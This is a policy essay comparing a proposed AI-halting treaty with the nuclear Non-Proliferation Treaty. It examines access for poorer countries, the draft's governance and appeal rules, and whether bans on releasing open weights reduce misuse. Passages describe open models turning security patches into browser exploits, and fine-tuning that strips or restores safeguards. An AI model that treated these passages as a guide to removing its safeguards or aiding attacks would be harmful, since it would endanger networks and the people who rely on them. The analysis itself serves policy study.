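NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, the 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue. In an interview with Черненко (2026), *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»*, Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist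 six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

A deadlock over Iran is weak evidence that unequal terms are destroying the treaty. Nearly every country still belongs, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Countries without the bomb benefit when their neighbours don't build one either, and Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the 1961 UN resolution that led to the NPT. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. An unequal treaty can evidently be worth joining, but the NPT's record gives countries good reason to distrust promises without deadlines.

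### What the MIRI draft borrows

The MIRI draft follows the NPT in its preamble and structure, and offers a similar exchange. Members would give up large training runs in return for supervised use of AI chips and some assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but they don't specify in the main text how much access countries would get, at what price or for how long.

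Countries that stayed out of the MIRI draft's treaty would have trouble getting AI chips, because members would stop exporting both the chips and the equipment to make them. The NPT is more lenient. Article III lets members sell nuclear material for peaceful use to any country without nuclear weapons, if inspectors can check the material. Under the MIRI draft, a country that was willing to let inspectors monitor its imported chips but rejected the research ban would presumably get no chips.

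Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries, "even if some are reluctant", and would allow economic sanctions where stronger incentives were necessary. Members could go further and disrupt the project of a country or group working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the danger justifies this because they estimate that, if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement therefore can't let a country opt out, as India did with the nuclear treaty. A government that doubted the danger would see these measures as coercion.

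China has complained about limits of this kind. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on closing the gap in access to AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the time that a planned American rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips would divide the world's standards and rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Under the MIRI draft, China would help impose a much stricter division on other countries.

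### What countries without laboratories would lose

Most countries that joined the NPT agreed not to acquire a weapon they had never had, whereas a release ban would deny people new versions of something they already use in hospitals, schools and small companies. Few governments can pay for a frontier model of their own. With published weights, they can adapt someone else's model to local languages and run it where no foreign company or government can switch it off.

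Regional projects already work this way. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. In Chile, the research centre CENIA based Latam-GPT on one of Meta's Llama models. Under a release ban, such teams could keep using old models, but each year their work would fall further behind the models sold by American and Chinese companies. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models gives these countries a concrete reason not to rely on buying access. A treaty that left them no alternative would extend the dominance of a few companies to the countries where they are based.

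Governments have also begun to raise these concerns. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 delegations discussed AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI governance must pay attention to developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide. Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) that Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would be excluded from AI's basic benefits, and Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.

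These governments were not rejecting international rules. Pakistan is especially relevant because it accepted the case for slowing down in its statement and is one of the few countries that never joined the NPT. Pakistan would probably judge an AI treaty by what it offered countries outside the leading group.

Open weights don't make a country fully independent, however. It still has to buy chips, mostly designed by American companies, and train people to run them. It also depends on foreign developers to publish the next model.

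### The vote on technological dependence

On 24 November 2026, a UN economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the draft's sixth paragraph says open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen countries' digital sovereignty and help them develop their own technology. The draft also calls for wider access to computing power and training data. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

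The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and put self-reliance above access to a wide choice of products and partners. Britain said countries should decide for themselves which models suited them. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said supporters wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

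Developing countries did not vote as a bloc. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports that Mexico voted in favour and Paraguay against. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the UN's second global dialogue on AI governance. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while Antipov and Коммерсантъ report 42. The higher figure may be an error, since EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade vote at that meeting.

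The vote shows that open models have become part of an older argument about dependence on foreign technology. No limit on releasing them was before the committee, so the vote doesn't show that 79 governments would refuse a treaty imposing one. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure. Russia has its own reasons to promote technology that Western governments can't withhold. China's support for the draft matters most for a release ban, because China would have to help lead any workable treaty and has now endorsed a text that treats open models as a way to gain sovereignty.

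### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh and count. A country that gives some of this material away has less left. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them. Refusing to share weights is therefore harder to excuse, because the leading countries could cite danger or lost revenue but not scarcity.

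AI chips are more like uranium than model weights are, because chips are scarce physical objects made in a few factories. The nuclear comparison therefore fits a cap on training better than a ban on releasing weights, since governments would enforce the cap by tracking chips.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI. A country can generate nuclear electricity without owning a bomb, although the plants that enrich fuel for reactors can also enrich uranium for weapons. The same language model weights that help a doctor read a scan report may help someone else attack a hospital's network. Under the NPT, countries that gave up nuclear weapons could keep their reactors. A release ban would make countries give up both uses of the published model, so the haves-and-have-nots objection is stronger against a ban than against the NPT.

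A training cap would treat countries much more equally than the NPT does. The NPT let the five nuclear powers go on building warheads, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid American and Chinese companies to train new models above 10^24 FLOP and would subject them to inspection. A training run of that size would need about $1.9 million in computing, based on the cost DeepSeek reported for its own model. Many poorer governments could afford that, so Kenya, for example, could in principle train a new model as large as any that OpenAI would still be allowed to train.

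The cap would not apply to existing models, and teams like those in Singapore and Chile could keep adapting them within limits. At six operations per weight for each token, a team could train a 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion more tokens without permission, or about 240 billion with approval. Most African languages have far less text online than that, so a team building a Yoruba version of Llama would run out of text long before the treaty restricted it.

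But even equal rules would preserve a head start, because American companies would keep closed models trained far above the cap and nobody else could legally train a rival. The nearest nuclear precedent is the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Its rules are the same for everyone, but India rejected it partly because the nuclear powers would keep what they had learned from about 2,000 earlier tests and had accepted no deadline for disarming. A government with no frontier laboratory could object to a training cap on similar grounds, although it would be far better off than a country without the bomb, because it would have published models only about three months behind the closed ones.

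Most data centres would also stay where they are, even if owners had to move some smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with many chips could abandon the agreement and resume training quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories instead, they write, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the more permissive plan so that people could keep using existing AI. This choice preserves the leaders' advantage, because only a country with large data centres could credibly threaten to leave. Dismantling the chips would narrow that gap, but it would take AI services away from the countries that complain of too little access.

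Scher and colleagues reply that if superintelligence threatens everyone, countries outside the race now bear the risk without any say over the companies creating it, and a halt would protect them as much as the United States. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how likely the danger is, and it works only for a training cap, since a release ban would let the race continue.

### What sharing the benefits would require

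The NPT's drafters had to deal with a device that had both peaceful and military uses. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives that were indistinguishable from bombs. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would keep the explosives but make the benefits available to other members without discrimination. They would charge as little as possible, and nothing for research and development. No country ever received a peaceful explosion under the article, because such explosions proved impractical and unpopular.

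Article V is still a useful standard for an AI treaty. If the leaders alone may hold new frontier weights, they could charge other members what it costs to run the models and nothing for the research. Companies that host open-weight models already charge roughly this way, since they didn't pay for the training. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by charging well above that level, so governments would have to compensate them or force them to accept less.

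A low price would not help a country if another government could cut off its access. The nuclear field has a modest precedent for guaranteed supply. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A member in good standing can buy from it if its usual supply fails and it can't get fuel elsewhere. An AI treaty could create a similar reserve of computing power, spread over several countries and open to any member that kept the rules. The United States or China would have to give up the power to block a customer for unrelated political reasons, and either would probably be reluctant to do so.

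Experience with Article IV also suggests stating amounts in a treaty's text. India's 1974 explosion used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then tightened their controls, which made some equipment harder to buy even for countries that had joined the NPT and kept its rules. Iran Daily, an Iranian state newspaper, complains that non-nuclear countries pursuing peaceful technology have been treated with suspicion despite their rights under Article IV. Iran's complaint is weak evidence because the country concealed an enrichment plant until 2002. But its case shows that a general right does little to secure supplies when suppliers suspect a hidden purpose, and almost any large group of AI chips could arouse that suspicion.

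Offering each of 150 countries a minimum set of hardware would be cheap, at around $110 million in 2025 prices. Each set would be twenty-four H100s, which cost about $750,000 and would hold Kimi K3's weights comfortably. Under inspection, it would serve a ministry or a few university departments. Serving a whole population would require many more chips, a reliable electricity supply and trained staff. Zambia's abstention shows that some governments don't yet have secure funding even to attend the negotiations.

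Countries without AI laboratories could also ask for the weights of existing closed models as a condition of joining. Scher and colleagues would already let people keep using today's models, so by their reasoning sharing the weights would not defeat the purpose of a training cap. Sharing them could still help people attack computer networks, as the release of GLM-5.3 did, so a government might reasonably withhold the models best at hacking. Apart from protecting its companies' revenue, it would have a weaker case for withholding the others.

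The MIRI draft contains no such promise, and a vague offer of access would repeat the weakness of the NPT's Article VI. Members could protect themselves by making the treaty expire unless they voted to renew it. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and lost their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last as long as the danger does, so they would resist a fixed end date. One compromise would keep the training cap in force but let the chip export controls lapse if the promised computing power did not arrive.

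## Who would decide which models may be published?

Even under a treaty that treated every country fairly, somebody would have to set the thresholds, approve or refuse training runs, and decide which research is too dangerous to publish. Open-source developers can object that an unelected body of international experts has no standing to make these decisions for them. Belrose's warning about tyranny concerned what enforcers might do with their power, but this objection applies even if they are honest and competent.

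Opponents of an international body that decides which models may be published object that developers never consented to its authority, and that governments that did consent may find that the rules change afterwards. They also object that most countries may have no representative on the body, and that its members may not be accountable to the people their decisions affect. A developer who is refused permission may get no reasons and have nowhere to appeal. Governments or companies may take control of the body for their own purposes, and it may rely on secret evidence that outsiders can't check.

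### The two bodies in the MIRI draft

Article III would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General to run the technical body. It would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the Council could act, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues expect that other countries with leverage over AI may join the Council later, but MIRI's May 2026 summary says it might "perhaps ultimately" consist of these two. The Council could invite other governments of its choice to a debate, but they would have no vote.

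The Director-General would serve four years, renewable once, unless the Council ended the appointment early. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster exempt from monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so either government could end it by withholding consent. This is a real check on the experts, but Article III doesn't define a security risk or specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapsed.

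The draft has no rule on releasing weights, so officials in the Research Controls division would most directly decide what people may publish, by determining which research to ban. Every member country would have a representative there, though the United States and China could veto the division's decisions. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move a boundary, but it would have no deadline for answering.

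The Council could also amend the agreement. Other member countries could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", yet their article requires only two governments to agree. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it.

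### A university asks for permission

Suppose the Netherlands has joined, and a Dutch university wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and publish the weights. That is enough to train a model of 7 billion weights on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The computing would cost about $93,000 at the rate DeepSeek reported, and would take sixteen H100s about five weeks. The run is a twentieth of the size that the MIRI draft would ban, but five times the size at which monitoring begins.

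The Dutch government would first report the run to the technical body, with all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would visit the training site and check that the code used only methods on the approved list. Each would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. Article IV gives them no deadline and doesn't require them to explain a refusal or to approve a run that meets all the rules.

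If the Chinese inspector refused, the university would have no right of appeal under the agreement. The Dutch government could raise a concern with China, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that failed, the Dutch government could ask the Executive Council to rule on the dispute. But the Council acts only by consensus, so China could block a ruling against its own inspector. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its provision that lets countries agree to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

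Even if both inspectors approved the run, the technical body could pause it, or a whole class of runs, because of "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Once the model was finished, the university could apparently publish its weights without asking anyone. The inspectors could prevent publication only by refusing the run.

The university would fare better under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article IV, an international agency would have thirty days to respond, and silence would count as approval. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, but the Dutch government could appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or council. The council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries from different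 regions, and would decide most questions by majority. All member countries would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy and fill the ten elected seats.

MIRI's November draft has none of this. Scher and colleagues explain that an agreement can respond most quickly if few countries have to approve a change. But this leaves the power with two governments, which is the draft's main problem. Complaints about unelected experts miss it, since the experts could do little for more than thirty days against the wishes of either government. An American developer could at least vote against the government that sent one of the inspectors, while the Dutch university would depend on two governments that Dutch voters have no say in choosing.

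### Who decides in existing bodies?

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member countries elects the other 22. No member has a veto, so in June 2025 the board could find Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3, even though China and Russia voted against. A country can take most disputes over its inspection agreement to arbitration, but not a finding of breach. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates this board, but a council of two members, each with a veto, has little in common with it.

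National governments, not the IAEA, decide whether a company may build a reactor or a physicist may publish a paper. In many countries, people can challenge those decisions in court.

The *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) separates scientific questions from political ones. When somebody proposes adding a drug to its lists, the World Health Organization assesses the drug's harms and medical usefulness, and its assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member countries, then votes and may also consider economic, social and legal factors. Adding a drug requires a two-thirds majority. Patients and drug companies cannot request a review of the decision, but any country that has joined the convention has 180 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for one, and the council can reverse the decision.

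Open expert advice can restrain governments under this system. In 2015 China wanted international controls on ketamine. The WHO advised against them because many poor countries rely on the drug as an anaesthetic, and the commission postponed its decision. But separating science from politics doesn't prevent every mistake, as the obstacles to cannabis research show.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has much less power. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel reviews evidence and publishes reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so it makes no decisions that anyone could appeal.

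None of these bodies lets an official from one country stop a research project in another. An AI treaty could follow the drug convention more closely. Experts would publish an assessment of a proposed threshold, and a large group of governments would vote on it.

### Capture and secret evidence

The United States and China would also pay for the technical body, because under Article III its regular budget comes only from members of the Executive Council. The earlier draft would share the cost among all members, but this wouldn't guarantee independence either. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, campaigned to remove its director-general, José Bustani. Member countries voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal for international staff later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

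Companies could also gain influence less visibly, because the technical body would probably have to recruit from the leading developers. Article III contains no rule on conflicts of interest.

Article XIII might also keep open-source developers from ever seeing the best evidence for relaxing a threshold. The technical body would test new models to help decide whether to change the thresholds, and might give governments a summary, but would keep the details secret by default. It could publish them if the Director-General thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Alarming results could meet that condition, but a finding that a threshold was needlessly strict would hardly do so.

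### The case for expert control

Supporters of a treaty have good reason to want specialists who can act quickly, because a threshold can become outdated within months as training methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think that officials should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". The treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would have its members meet at least once a year to revise them, which may be too slow after a sudden breakthrough. Legislators already delegate such decisions in their own laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves revisions of its threshold to the EU's AI Office.

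Speed matters much less when an inspector refuses a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet and the university can wait for an appeal without endangering anyone. The need for fast decisions therefore justifies the Director-General's emergency powers, but not the lack of an appeal.

Expertise also can't settle how much risk people should accept. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave that decision to national AI safety institutes. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* argues that somebody has to decide how close is too close to losing control, and that the institutes are best placed to do it. It suggests that developers show that the risk of losing control is below 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which it presents as the standard for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. The two figures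 may measure different things, but even with the nuclear comparison, somebody still has to choose a number.

The institutes also can't yet measure whether a model meets such a number. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. As supporters argue, somebody has to decide, but legislators could choose the acceptable level of risk and leave the institutes to judge whether a model exceeds it. National institutes would at least answer to the developer's own government, but many countries have no such institute, and Scholefield and colleagues note that several institutions in China share the work.

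Supporters can also argue that countries consent to the experts' authority by joining. This argument works well for rules that a parliament can read before ratifying them, but less well for the MIRI draft, because ratifying it would also mean accepting any amendment the United States and China later agreed on.

A country would find it hard to leave the agreement. It would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its clusters above the 16-chip limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend these barriers because one departure could restart the race. They may be right, but a country's consent to the agreement counts for less when it can hardly withdraw that consent.

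Supporters of binding limits also reply that nobody elected the executives who now decide which frontier models to build, and that those decisions affect everyone too. This is a fair criticism of companies that say they speak for the public, but open-source developers can answer that they don't need an executive's permission to publish their own models.

### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

A treaty could meet much of the objection with ordinary legal safeguards. The table shows what three of the drafts offer.

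| Safeguard | MIRI draft | Draft on the book's website | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Numerical thresholds, but no full list of grounds for refusing a run | Numerical thresholds, but no full list of grounds for refusing a run | Left to the safety institutes |
| Seats for open-source developers | None | None | None |
| Reasons for a refusal | Not required | Not required | Not required |
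| Independent appeal | None | Governments can appeal delays, but only to the agency itself | None |
| Expiry dates | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days | None |

The MIRI draft could set better criteria without giving up much. It could require the technical body to publish its list of approved methods, and require inspectors to approve any run that used only those methods and stayed below the cap. Others could then check whether a refusal was justified. Scher and colleagues might reply that no list can anticipate every danger, but the technical body could still pause a run that produced something unexpected.

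The International Labour Organization is a precedent for giving seats to people outside government. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately. Employers and workers have organisations that can choose delegates, but it is less clear who would choose them for open-source developers, who range from volunteers on r/LocalLLaMA to companies like Alibaba. Giving developers votes on the thresholds could also let those companies shape the rules for their own models. It would make more sense to give developers a few seats on the panel that maintains the list of approved methods, since they know which methods people use outside the largest laboratories. Those who took the seats would have to declare their financial interests.

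The MIRI draft already requires reasons for some decisions. Under Article XII, a country that sabotaged or bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence would have to explain publicly what it had targeted, why, and when it would stop. The Executive Council would have to explain any amendment it proposed. But an inspector who refused a university's training run would not have to explain the refusal. Requiring reasons for refusals too should be easy, though officials would have to withhold some details, such as how a model could help someone make a virus more contagious.

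An independent appeals process would change more. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, offers one possible basis for it. The convention they outline would leave political decisions to a council, scientific advice to a commission and disputes to a separate adjudication mechanism. This would help the Dutch university only if developers, and not just governments, could bring cases.

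The UN has shown that an international body can accept such a review even when it relies on secret evidence. In 2001 it put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and European authorities froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the European measure in 2008, partly because nobody had told him what the evidence was. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the responsible committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council. Under a similar rule for training runs, China alone couldn't keep a refusal in force. China and the United States would probably resist giving up that power, and both would have to agree to the treaty.

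Expiry dates are harder to design when two governments have vetoes. If the training cap lapsed unless both agreed to renew it, either could end the whole system, or threaten to, during an unrelated dispute. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, but this is a goal, not an expiry date for the rules. Bans on particular research topics are better suited to expiry. Each could lapse after two years unless the technical body published its reasons for renewing it. A government might still veto a renewal, but losing one research ban would do less damage than losing the cap, and officials couldn't keep an outdated ban by doing nothing.

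## Would the limits prevent harm, or only move releases elsewhere?

Even a treaty with fair procedures would do little good if developers outside it went on publishing the same models. Opponents of limits often say that rules bind only the people who obey them. This is a strong objection to a national ban. Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, so people who lost access to new American models could use Chinese ones instead. The objection is weaker against a treaty, which might bind Chinese developers too.

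### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. For example, an open model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if a search engine explains it equally well. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based their argument on this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They reviewed studies of misuse, from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found that most had not fully compared open models with the tools people already had. The lack of such comparisons doesn't show that the risk is small.

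In 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this risk in biology and hacking by fine-tuning gpt-oss for malicious use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, the altered model might slightly increase what people could do in biology. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

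The comparison with other open models weakens the argument, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had published nothing, gpt-oss would have added much more. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, even though open models as a group add a lot. A treaty would apply to all of these releases, so the right comparison is with a world where nobody publishes new models above the threshold. The low marginal risk of each model is therefore a good argument against restricting only one company or country, but a poor argument against restricting them all.

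Evidence from 2026 suggests that the added risk is larger in hacking. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Closed models of similar ability had existed for months, but their owners can refuse requests and ban customers. The risk an open model adds therefore depends on what those owners already let an ordinary criminal do, which may be much less than the closed models can do.

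Actual harm is harder to trace to open weights. In October 2026 a run of serious software flaws became known as "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who had co-written the June op-ed against a ban, responded with the post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). But *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the researchers who found the best-known flaws, in the programming language PHP, had used models from OpenAI and Google. The episode supports the claim that AI finds flaws quickly better than it supports the claim that open weights are to blame.

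Developers can also reduce the added risk themselves. Moonshot says that before it published the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But someone might restore that ability by fine-tuning, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 in the meantime.

### How far behind are open models?

Withholding a closed model gains less time when open models catch up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May.

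The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

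All these figures may understate the lag. Raschka points out that companies have closed models they haven't released. Open models also seem to do relatively worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, perhaps because developers can't train on them. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, put the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

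Both sides can cite a short gap as evidence. Objectors can argue that it makes a limit covering only some developers a brief delay at best. If the United States alone had banned open releases in November, the ban would have kept Ergo from the public, but people could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Supporters of limits value the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare before everyone gets a new ability. The British institute warns that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful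 hacking abilities to well-meaning people. A treaty supporter could reply that nobody has tried binding open developers. If they obeyed a release ban, the gap would keep growing for as long as the ban lasted.

### Who would have to wait?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the objection mathematically. A hypothetical laboratory has built an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and Commey compares four release policies to find which would be best for society.

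If a laboratory keeps its model closed, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies or organised criminal groups might steal the weights, train on the model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or download a rival's release. Many defenders have fewer alternatives. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any, and the number of such attackers grows as public access gets easier.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, independently of each other. In the baseline case attackers find one at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years, on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. A substitute is either good enough or useless, and sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from any published model. The value of each policy to society is:

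W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit from the model at time t, including privacy and competition. H(t) is the expected harm, which rises as attackers' abilities outgrow defenders'. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later years, by about 30% per year in the baseline case. I is a one-off expected loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall published weights.

If sophisticated attackers find substitutes for withheld weights faster than defenders do, withholding gives them more time with the capability than defenders get. Release may still be the worse policy, because it also helps opportunistic attackers. In a simpler version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, release can be better than control, but only if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than a certain rate. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough,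 control is better no matter how fast they find them.

The table gives each policy's baseline score (higher is better) and how often it came first when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Baseline score | Came first |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
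| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case of Commey's model, selected defenders would have the AI model for 1.72 years before the public did. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of inputs, and in 7.7% with a narrower range. These percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Commey's model can't settle the dispute, but it shows what each side would have to measure, starting with how long different groups take to find substitutes.

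### If every major developer is bound

Commey studies one laboratory's choice while its rivals remain free to publish. The equations also suggest what a treaty would change, because they add up the rates at which each group could gain access by different routes. If no major developer could publish, attackers could no longer rely on rivals' releases, but theft, leaks and secret development would remain. Sophisticated attackers would wait longer for access, which strengthens the case for control.

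Defenders would wait longer too, and they would probably lose more, because hospitals, unlike spy agencies, can't steal weights. Suppose a treaty halved both rates, and a unit of attacking ability does as much harm as a unit of defensive ability prevents. In the simpler version of the model, with the baseline values, delaying attackers avoids about 0.17 units of harm a year and delaying defenders removes about 0.17 units of protection, so the two effects almost cancel. A treaty that slowed only attackers would keep the whole gain, so a treaty's value depends heavily on whether defenders get access some other way.

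Supporters have a better argument about opportunistic attackers, who use whatever models are available. A national ban barely affects them while they can download foreign models, but a treaty that also covered those models would keep new abilities from most of these attackers. The claim that limits restrain only those who choose to obey them is roughly right about spy agencies but wrong about people who lack the skill or money to get around a limit.

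People who fear a catastrophe would also set the irreversible loss very high in Commey's model, and control would then be the better choice in the model no matter how quickly attackers found substitutes. They disagree with open-source developers about the size of that loss, which Commey treats as an input.

### Would people use AI out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that restrictions can leave governments knowing less about how people use AI. If people can't get open weights and nobody offers a supervised alternative, some will use unapproved tools in secret. Others will depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers that Western rules don't reach.

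The evidence on whether releases would move elsewhere comes mostly from analogies. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules to get useful technology, but not how many would evade a ban on weights. A workplace ban also differs from a worldwide release ban because employees can still open ChatGPT on their phones, while a release ban might leave no new frontier weights to find.

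The chip-level controls that Gomes prefers would start with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would lose some of their capability without regular proof of compliance.

The rule about verified installations is hard to reconcile with open weights, because a developer can't let anyone run a frontier model on any machine if the model may run only where hardware can verify it. The plan would keep smaller models open but seems to come close to banning the release of frontier model weights.

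Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and doesn't claim that open models are safe or that restrictions always fail. The hardware plan would leave old chips without the controls working for years. Governments could also use the controls to monitor legitimate research, suppress a company's competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. To prevent such abuse, Gomes wants any shutdown to require authorisation from several parties and the rules to expire unless renewed.

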